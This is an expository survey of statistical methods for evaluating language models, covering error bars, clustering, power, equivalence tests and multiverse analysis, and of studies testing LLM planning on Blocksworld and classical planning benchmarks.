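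In a second experiment, people took the role of the target, and Moore and colleagues lowered the chance level from 10% to 7.5%, based on a simulation of a player who reveals six facts at random. Lowering the bar after a failed hypothesis should worry a reader, but they disclosed the change and it made no difference here. In the first experiment o3's 6% was below both levels, and in the second its 51% in the hidden condition was far above both. The exclusions in the second experiment could have affected the results much more. Of 413 games, the researchers excluded 47 that were unfinished and another 182 because the human target's opening choice did not match the values they had been assigned, which left 184. Because one rule removed so much of the data, it matters more whether the researchers fixed that rule beforehand than exactly where they set the chance level.

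*Before the Choice* (2026) sets out a protocol that tests for planning inside a model by checking whether its activations contain information about later steps before it acts. The researchers froze the procedure and its 16 predictors, ran the model on 4,800 locked test worlds, and sealed the activations separately from the correct answers. They then opened both for a single analysis, with no retraining or threshold changes afterwards. On the development data, the main predictor had scored 0.030, barely above chance (about 0.028), while a control that used only the text and the model's choice had scored 0.156. Freezing the procedure prevented the researchers from adjusting the predictor until it beat the control on the test worlds.

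## Sample size, repeated runs and the analysis of results

Suppose an experimenter registers a study, runs a model once, and finds that it solves 80% of 400 planning problems. Another 400 problems of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, and so would a second run on the same problems. Registration doesn't remove this variation, so the experimenter has to measure it in the analysis.

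Few researchers who tested language models did so before Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collected the standard formulas for them. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the observed score and the score on that whole population. For a proportion p of n independent items it is

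SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For 80% of 400 problems the standard error is 2.0 points, so the interval runs from 76% to 84%.

### Why a score varies

Some problems are harder than others, and a model may solve the same problem on one run and fail it on the next. If x is a problem's chance of being solved and σ² the variance of single answers to it, then

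Var(score) = ( Var(x) + average σ² / K ) / n

with K answers per problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

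The researcher should average the scores of the K answers to each problem before computing the standard error, because ten answers to each of 400 problems are not 4,000 independent items. The standard error should also include the variation between problems, which the spread between runs misses because every run uses the same problems. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, used only the spread between runs, and its intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

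An analysis can treat the test problems as fixed if its conclusions are only about those problems. NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test problems themselves) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on the population they represent). A claim that a model can plan is about generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

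Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. In his true-or-false example, doing so rounds each question's chance of success to 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions (the data noise) from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at temperature 1. Wang found a similar shift in real data from a coding benchmark, where data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Averaging repeated answers can remove prediction noise but not data noise, so researchers gain nothing by lowering the temperature, and it changes the behaviour they are studying.

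Prompt wording adds another component. For tests that a program can grade, Messing's formula reduces to

Var(mean) = σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_item×prompt / (N V) + σ²_run / (N V R)

with N items, V wordings and R runs. If V is 1, the second term stays the same however many items the researcher adds. More items then give a narrower interval around the result for one particular prompt. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. When one language model judged the answers with one prompt, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, and they had done better at 100.

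The share of variance due to prompt wording depends on which wordings the researcher includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing's four wordings gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. *Brittlebench* (2026), which also adds typos and runs words together, attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to changes that preserve the meaning.

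Researchers usually choose model versions deliberately, so the versions are not a sample from a population, and Messing treats the model as a fixed factor. Researchers should report each version separately unless their claim is about an average over several models.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model attempts 400 planning problems twice, once with normal names for the objects and once with arbitrary names. It solves 320 (80%) with normal names and 288 (72%) with arbitrary names. It solves 268 problems in both versions, 52 only with normal names and 20 only with arbitrary names, and it fails the other 60 in both versions.

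An experimenter who kept only the two percentages would have to treat them as separate samples:

SE_unpaired = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 400 ) = 3.0 points

But the problems are the same in both conditions, so the experimenter can compare each problem with itself and cancel out its difficulty. Let b be the number solved only with normal names and c the number solved only with new ones:

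SE_paired = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ) = 2.1 points

This formula leaves out the 268 and 60 problems with the same result in both versions. McNemar's test also uses only the disagreements. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives its statistic as (b − c)² / (b + c), which is 14.2 here, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. When disagreements are few, the exact version in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) is safer. For these results, it computes the probability of getting at least 52 heads in 72 tosses of a fair coin.

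Both calculations assume that the 400 problems are independent. Suppose instead that the experimenter made them from 40 templates, with ten problems each. If renaming does more harm in some templates than in others, ten problems from one template carry less information than ten unrelated problems. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

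design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of items per template, and r is the correlation of the analyzed quantity among items from the same template. For a paired comparison, that quantity is the difference between the two versions. With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 problems provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. The paired standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, to 3.5 points.

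| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the 8-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.0 | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Paired, problems independent | 2.1 | 3.9 to 12.1 |
| Paired, 40 templates of 10 | 3.5 | 1.2 to 14.8 |

If the problems were independent, the unpaired analysis would show that renaming lowers the score, and the paired analysis would also show that the drop is probably at least 4 points. Because the problems come from templates, neither interval is valid. The corrected interval still excludes zero (p = 0.02), so the experimenter may conclude that this model does worse on problems of this kind when the names change. However, the drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points, so the experimenter should not call it large.

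Even that conclusion holds only for the one prompt tested. If the effect of renaming varied between equally good prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for prompts in general would be √(3.5² + 3²) = 4.6 points, and the interval would include zero. Using four prompts would reduce the standard error to about 3.8 points.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. The corrected one was 1.88 times as large, which implies r ≈ 0.28 for the scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large. In a real study the researcher doesn't need to guess r, because the data give the clustered error directly:

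SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

where d_ic is the difference on item i of template c and d̄ is the average difference. If whole templates respond alike, their deviations add up before squaring, and the error grows.

### Small samples and mixed models

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have too few items for this. If a model solves 20 out of 20 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were certainly 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval,

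[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96,

which runs from 84% to 100% in this case. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same answer. In their simulations with 100 independent items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For small paired or clustered data sets, only the Bayesian methods came close to the promised rate. The main simulations favoured those methods somewhat, because the data came from the same distributions that the methods assumed, but the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones when the assumptions were wrong.

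Miller's formulas were for large samples, so the two papers disagree less than the title suggests. At 100 items, ignoring templates can be a far bigger mistake than using the bell curve. With clustered data, though, the sample size that matters is the number of clusters, which is only 40 in the worked example. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction. One simple correction is to use a t-distribution, here with 39 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval by 3%. With eight templates, it would widen the interval much more. An alternative is the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data. The researcher has to resample whole templates, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition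 Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

Other critics want a different kind of model altogether. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a set of slides from a 2025 talk, calls Miller's paper statistically correct but "very myopic", since generalized linear models have solved most of these problems for decades. NIST recommends the mixed version of such models and tried it on 22 language models. For the renaming experiment it could be

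log( p / (1 − p) ) = β_0 + β_1 × renamed + u_template + w_template × renamed + v_item

The β terms are fixed effects, as in the regression that Momennejad and colleagues used for CogEval. The u, w and v terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions whose spread it estimates. The w term allows renaming to hurt performance more on some templates than on others. Leaving it out means assuming that renaming has the same effect (in log-odds) on every template, which makes the interval too narrow for the same reason as in the second row of the table.

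NIST found that mixed models usually gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Mixed models also estimate the difficulty of each item, much as item response theory does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a mixed model with a random intercept per cluster gives the same correction as Miller's formula if items are equally correlated in every cluster. If some clusters are much more repetitive than others, the mixed model still uses one pooled value for the correlation, while Miller's formula estimates the right variance. For one registered comparison, the paired and clustered standard error seems better because it is easier to check. A mixed model is more useful when a design varies prompts, models and problem types together.

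### Power

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of independent items needed as

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true differences between items, and the σ² terms are the prediction noise in each condition, divided by the number of runs. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions.

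By the same arithmetic, the renaming experiment was too small. Its smallest detectable drop is 2.80 × 3.5, or 9.8 points, and it had only a 63% chance of detecting a true drop of 8 points. To detect a drop of 5 points, it would need about 545 independent problems, or 1,530 if each template supplied ten. Writing more problems from the same 40 templates would not be enough, because the standard error could not fall below 2.9 points. Spreading the original 400 problems over 80 templates would lower the standard error to 2.8 points without adding any runs.

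A researcher with a problem generator should add new items and templates before repeating runs, because a new item reduces both the noise from differences in difficulty and the noise in a model's predictions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, so they are better kept for tests with a fixed supply of items. Messing found that running each MMLU question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that spent the same budget on new questions and wordings. Messing was estimating single scores, where differences in difficulty dominate. Wang recommends averaging over runs, which helps more when two models are compared on the same questions, because this pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty and leaves mostly prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone reduced the detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points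 to 8, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

### Several comparisons

A researcher who tests four renaming schemes has four chances of a false alarm. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.77. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Only the first result is significant, since 0.022 exceeds 0.0167. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/4, and counts all results up to that rank as significant. Here the first three results qualify.

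The Holm correction suits a short list of confirmatory hypotheses, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a broad search. With either method, the researcher has to correct for every comparison made. *evalci* therefore corrects across all pairs of models it compares, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### When no drop appears

Suppose that, under the scheme with p = 0.77, the model solved 36 problems only with normal names and 32 only with the new ones. The drop is 1 point, and with the same design effect its standard error is 3.4. This non-significant drop doesn't show that the model is robust to the renaming, because a small enough study will produce one almost every time. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 5.8 points to a loss of 7.8, so the experiment can't distinguish no effect from a loss almost as large as the 8 points in the first example.

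To support a claim of robustness, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher fixes a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the data. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The researcher rejects it, and concludes equivalence, if

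(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d) / SE > 1.645

where d is the observed difference. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −m and +m. With d = 1 and a margin of 5 points, the two values are 1.74 and 1.16, so the test fails. The experiment has shown neither a drop nor robustness. If only a loss would count against the claim, the second inequality is enough, and here it fails too.

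Researchers rarely state an equivalence margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a preregistered audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none of which had stated a margin in advance. Similar average scores can also hide differences on individual problems. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second.

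Singh's formula for the required number of items depends on p_d, the share of items on which the two conditions disagree:

n = ( (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β}) × √p_d / m )²

For those two versions and a margin of 2 points, it gives 2,730 items for a stated power of 80%, which appears to be too few. Singh uses 0.84 for z_{1−β}, which gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, but both must succeed, and the chance of that is only 60% when the true difference is zero. Power of 80% requires a value of 1.28, which raises the number of items to about 3,780. With that correction, certifying the invented renaming scheme within 5 points would take about 580 independent problems, or 1,630 in templates of ten.

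The choice of equivalence margin needs a reason from outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48, and repeats the test at 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin the data support, which would be 6.7 points in the renaming example. With a wide margin, two results can count as equivalent even when there is a real difference between them. *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of 10 points and found 12 models equivalent on English and Korean puzzles, although McNemar's test detected a difference of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A reader who cares about a difference of 4 points should not call those four models equally good in both languages.

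*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) collected results for 5,000 instances per condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence test used the averages of three runs. Recording an identifier for each instance would have allowed a paired test without further model calls.

### Summarising many specifications

A single analysis covers only one set of choices, so a multiverse analysis repeats it for every reasonable combination. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes the specification curve as a version that displays the estimates in order, together with the decisions behind each. For example, four wordings, two token limits and three renaming schemes would give 24 specifications. The researcher would compute the drop for each, plot the drops from smallest to largest, and mark the wording, limit and scheme under each point. The plot would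 then show whether all the large drops occurred with the short token limit.

As Vaccaro advises, the researcher registers the 24 specifications and the summary rule beforehand. Suppose the average drop over the 24 is 6 points and the worst is 14. The average estimates the drop under a typical choice from this set. To find its standard error, the researcher should resample whole templates, recompute all 24 drops and their average each time, and take the standard deviation of those averages. Dividing the standard error for a single specification by √24 would be wrong, because the specifications share the same problems.

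The worst case is the natural summary for a claim that performance holds up under any reasonable wording, but it exaggerates the drop. If the true drop were 6 points under every specification, and the estimates had independent errors of 3.5 points, the largest of the 24 estimates would be about 13 points on average. The exaggeration is smaller when the specifications are tested on the same problems. Developers can benefit from the same effect by reporting only their best result. Messing estimates that submitting 27 variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing the best adds 56 rating points when one model judges with one prompt. Running the worst-case specification again on new problems and reporting the new estimate corrects the exaggeration.

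Statisticians disagree about whether an average across specifications is meaningful. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts an estimate-centric reading, where researchers draw one overall conclusion from all the specifications, with a specification-centric one, where they look for the choices that change the result. Most scholars favour the second, and it is safer when specifications measure different things. Averaging the results from Messing's faulty MMLU prompt with those from the four sound ones would have produced a number that described none of the five. An average is reasonable for prompts that the researcher has checked and regards as interchangeable, as long as the worst case and the full curve are reported with it.

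## Testing whether models can produce valid plans

The statistics in the previous section require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A program can do this for a planning problem, even if the plan has hundreds of steps and many different plans would work. This is a large part of why researchers so often use block-stacking problems to test whether language models can plan.

### A planning problem and its validator

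A planning problem consists of a domain, a starting state and a goal. The domain defines which facts can be true and which actions change them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) describes each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

Suppose three blocks, a, b and c, are on a table, and a robot arm can hold one block at a time. Block c is on a, and b stands alone. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. In PDDL the problem is:

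```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and the arm is not holding it. Any fact missing from the starting state is false. The domain, Blocksworld, has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
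|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, arm empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, arm empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, arm empty | holding x |
| stack x y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x y | x on y, x clear, arm empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty |

If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action is legal when all its preconditions are in s, and it changes the state to

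s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add

where del is the set of facts it makes false and add the set it makes true. A validator applies this rule to each action in turn. It rejects the plan at the first illegal action, and it also rejects a plan that runs to the end without reaching the goal.

| Plan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| pick-up a, stack a b | Rejected at step 1, because a is not clear |
| unstack c a, put-down c, pick-up a, stack a b | Legal, but rejected because b is not on c |
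| unstack c a, put-down c, pick-up b, stack b c, pick-up a, stack a b | Accepted, 6 actions |
| unstack c a, put-down c, pick-up a, stack a b, unstack a b, put-down a, pick-up b, stack b c, pick-up a, stack a b | Accepted, 10 actions |

The ten-action plan works on the goals in the order the problem lists them, and then has to take the tower apart again. No plan has fewer than six actions, because all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions. Both plans are valid, so both pass a test of satisficing planning, but only the shorter one passes a test of optimal planning. Researchers usually report coverage, which is the number or share of problems for which the model produces a valid plan. They sometimes also report the length of the shortest plan divided by the length of the model's plan, which is 0.6 for the ten-action plan.

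The distinction matters a lot in Blocksworld, where putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always gives a valid plan. Following this simple rule requires careful tracking of the blocks' positions but no search.

VAL, a widely used validator, also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, which helps diagnose errors. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) asked four older models for complete plans, and 89% of the failed plans contained an illegal action. Far fewer contained only legal actions but missed the goal.

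### PlanBench and the early failures

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues built PlanBench because most claims about models' planning were based on everyday tasks, where a model could retrieve a familiar answer. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt gave the rules in English and one solved example. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of the problems, and InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for 6.8%. When the prompt asked for a cost-optimal plan, GPT-4 scored 33.0%. It scored 31.8% when asked to predict the state that a given series of actions would produce, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of the blocks even when it didn't have to plan.

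*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested newer models on the same problems. The best conventional model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. No conventional model reached 5% on a disguised version, which replaces the names with misleading words but keeps the rules. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

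Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches systematically for a plan), solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Running o1-preview on the same problems cost about $42 per hundred. In 2024 it was therefore reasonable to say that language models planned badly and expensively, but the claim that they plan badly is now out of date.

### Frontier models against classical planners

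Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (November 2025, revised 2026) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The baselines were three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA was a common choice in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

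Corrêa and colleagues also made a disguised version of every problem by replacing all names with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner. The table gives the number of problems solved in each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld* | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
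| Floortile* (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban* (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport* (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

\* Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the domain in disguise.

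DecStar solved 227 problems and LAMA solved 204. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 ordinary problems and 203 disguised ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and 142, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and 93. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and no disguised ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is not statistically significant. The domain totals show that Gemini solved at least 45 problems that the planner did not, and the planner solved at least 34 that Gemini did not. McNemar's statistic is therefore at most 11² / 79, or 1.5, well below the significance threshold of 3.84, so the word "rival" in the paper's title is accurate. The differences between domains are much larger than the difference in the totals. Gemini solved every problem in Spanner, where the plans are repetitive, but only about half as many Rovers problems as the planner.

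Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 25.9% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 40.8% fewer. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. Some of its success in the recognised domains may therefore come from similar problems in its training data.

If that were the main explanation, disguise should have hurt Gemini more in the domains it did not recognise. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This supports Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that recall does not explain the result, though not decisively, because a model may use familiar material without mentioning it in the trace. Small differences within a domain also mean little, because each problem was attempted only once. Gemini 3 Pro, for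 example, solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35).

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table first, so its score there is better evidence that it can keep track of the blocks than that it can search for a plan.

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. For a problem already written in PDDL, a planner is therefore the better choice. The result matters as evidence of what models can do, and it probably underestimates the best current ones, since stronger models have followed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

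### When the test causes the failure

On the disguised problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which may explain some of its failures. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) started a much larger dispute about the causes of such failures.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were a checkers puzzle and Blocksworld. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens,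 and a simulator checked the moves.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

The clearest fault is in River Crossing. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people, where k is at most 3, only if N ≤ 2k − 1. With k = 3, the limit is five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues kept k = 3 for larger groups, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the models scored zero on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiment with only solvable sizes. An exhaustive computer search would have revealed the fault before any model was tested.

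The argument over output limits is less one-sided. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, at first assumed that a model had to list all its moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Commenters replied that the models wrote the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, the list for 12 disks would then take about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit. Most models had failed before nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens.

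Lawsen corrected the calculation and now argues that models stop early by choice. The evidence is a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This shows that some scores of zero come from abbreviated answers, but not how many.

Another of Lawsen's arguments is stronger. If each token is right with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, an answer of T tokens is right with probability p^T. With p = 0.999 and ten tokens per move, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and nine disks less than 1%. A constant error rate per token can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse in accuracy, because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer. The argument does not explain why the traces became shorter.

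Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a proper sample. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence of planning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues had found that giving models the algorithm did not help, which is better explained by trouble executing a long procedure than by trouble finding one.

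In Blocksworld, there was also a mismatch between the prompt, which asked for the fewest moves, and the simulator, which accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances, but there are fast methods for finding a plan that is nearly as short. A model that followed the instructions was attempting a much harder task than the one it was graded on.

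The paper still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 often failed to write out long, simple solutions correctly. That weakness is real, but it is narrower than the paper claimed and was not permanent. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift domain.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify what such a failure means by using puzzles with one box in a straight corridor, where the player only has to keep moving in one direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B still became unreliable beyond about 25 moves. Many long runs hit the 32,768-token limit, but mostly because the model was repeating itself, so a higher limit might not have helped.

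Monti and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so the model only had to describe the corridor in PDDL. Scores improved modestly, because the model still got the corridor's length wrong. The planner handled the search, so the remaining errors were not search errors. The test therefore largely measured counting, although it appeared to measure long-range planning.

### One planning ability or several?

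Coverage doesn't show which part of planning a model gets wrong, so ACPBench Hard, a benchmark built on 13 PDDL domains, uses eight types of question about planning problems. In the three-block example, for one type the model would have to name the actions that are legal at the start (picking up b, or unstacking c from a). For another, it would have to name a fact that can never become true, such as block a being on itself. For a third, it would have to name a landmark, a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan, such as the arm holding b.

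Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave all 1,040 items to 11 open-weight models and asked whether a single ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each test-taker i has an ability θ_i, each item j has a difficulty b_j, and the probability of a right answer is

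p_ij = σ(θ_i − b_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 points higher succeeds 88% of the time. The researcher estimates abilities and difficulties together from the record of which test-takers solved which problems. Here each test-taker was a model under one of three conditions: answering directly, reasoning in writing, or keeping notes in files.

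With two abilities, the model can take either of two forms:

compensatory: p_ij = σ(θ_i1 + θ_i2 − d_j)

noncompensatory: p_ij = σ(θ_i1 − b_j1) × σ(θ_i2 − b_j2)

Suppose all difficulties are 0 and a test-taker has abilities of 3 and 0. The compensatory formula gives a 95% chance of success, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. The noncompensatory formula gives 48%, and no increase in the stronger ability can raise it above 50%.

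The noncompensatory model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than the model with one, with an average error (negative log-likelihood) of 0.325 against 0.357. Two compensatory abilities hardly helped (0.353). Huang and colleagues also cite the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the sample size and L the likelihood, and lower values are better. The published values imply n = 9, although about 30 test-takers gave some 30,000 answers. This part of the evidence is fragile, because the same fits would favour a single ability with n = 10 or more. The held-out predictions are better evidence for more than one ability, but they don't favour two specifically, since the error falls slightly further with three and four.

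Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers questions about single actions and their immediate results, and structural enumeration, which covers what can ever become true and which facts must hold at some point in every plan. In a regression, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration. The coefficient for written reasoning was +1.81 for operational reasoning and −0.39 for structural enumeration.

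This result is easy to overinterpret because the formula multiplies two probabilities, so it can attribute a gain on structural questions to operational reasoning. Larger models did improve on some of these questions. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of the questions about reachable facts correctly, about twice the average for all the models.

In a preregistered follow-up that tested the interpretation more directly, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, computer-generated list of reachable facts, and its score on these questions rose from 57% to 70%. Asking the model to write a program to compute the list lowered the score to 35%, mostly because the programs were wrong. The model could evidently use the list but not produce it. On landmark questions, however, the complete list made no real difference (54% without it, 52% with it), which means much of the support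 for the interpretation comes from one type of question.

The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, and none was a leading closed model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 succeed at producing plans, but this does not show that they are good at structural enumeration, because a plan needs only one route to the goal, while proving that something can never happen requires ruling out every route.

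### Agents under checkable constraints

Recognising that a goal is impossible is useful in practice, but a benchmark containing only solvable problems doesn't test it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their 50, for example by removing the only truck in a city where a package had to be delivered. The models read the tasks in English, while a hidden PDDL version determined which actions were legal. The models recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts, so they rarely declared any task impossible.

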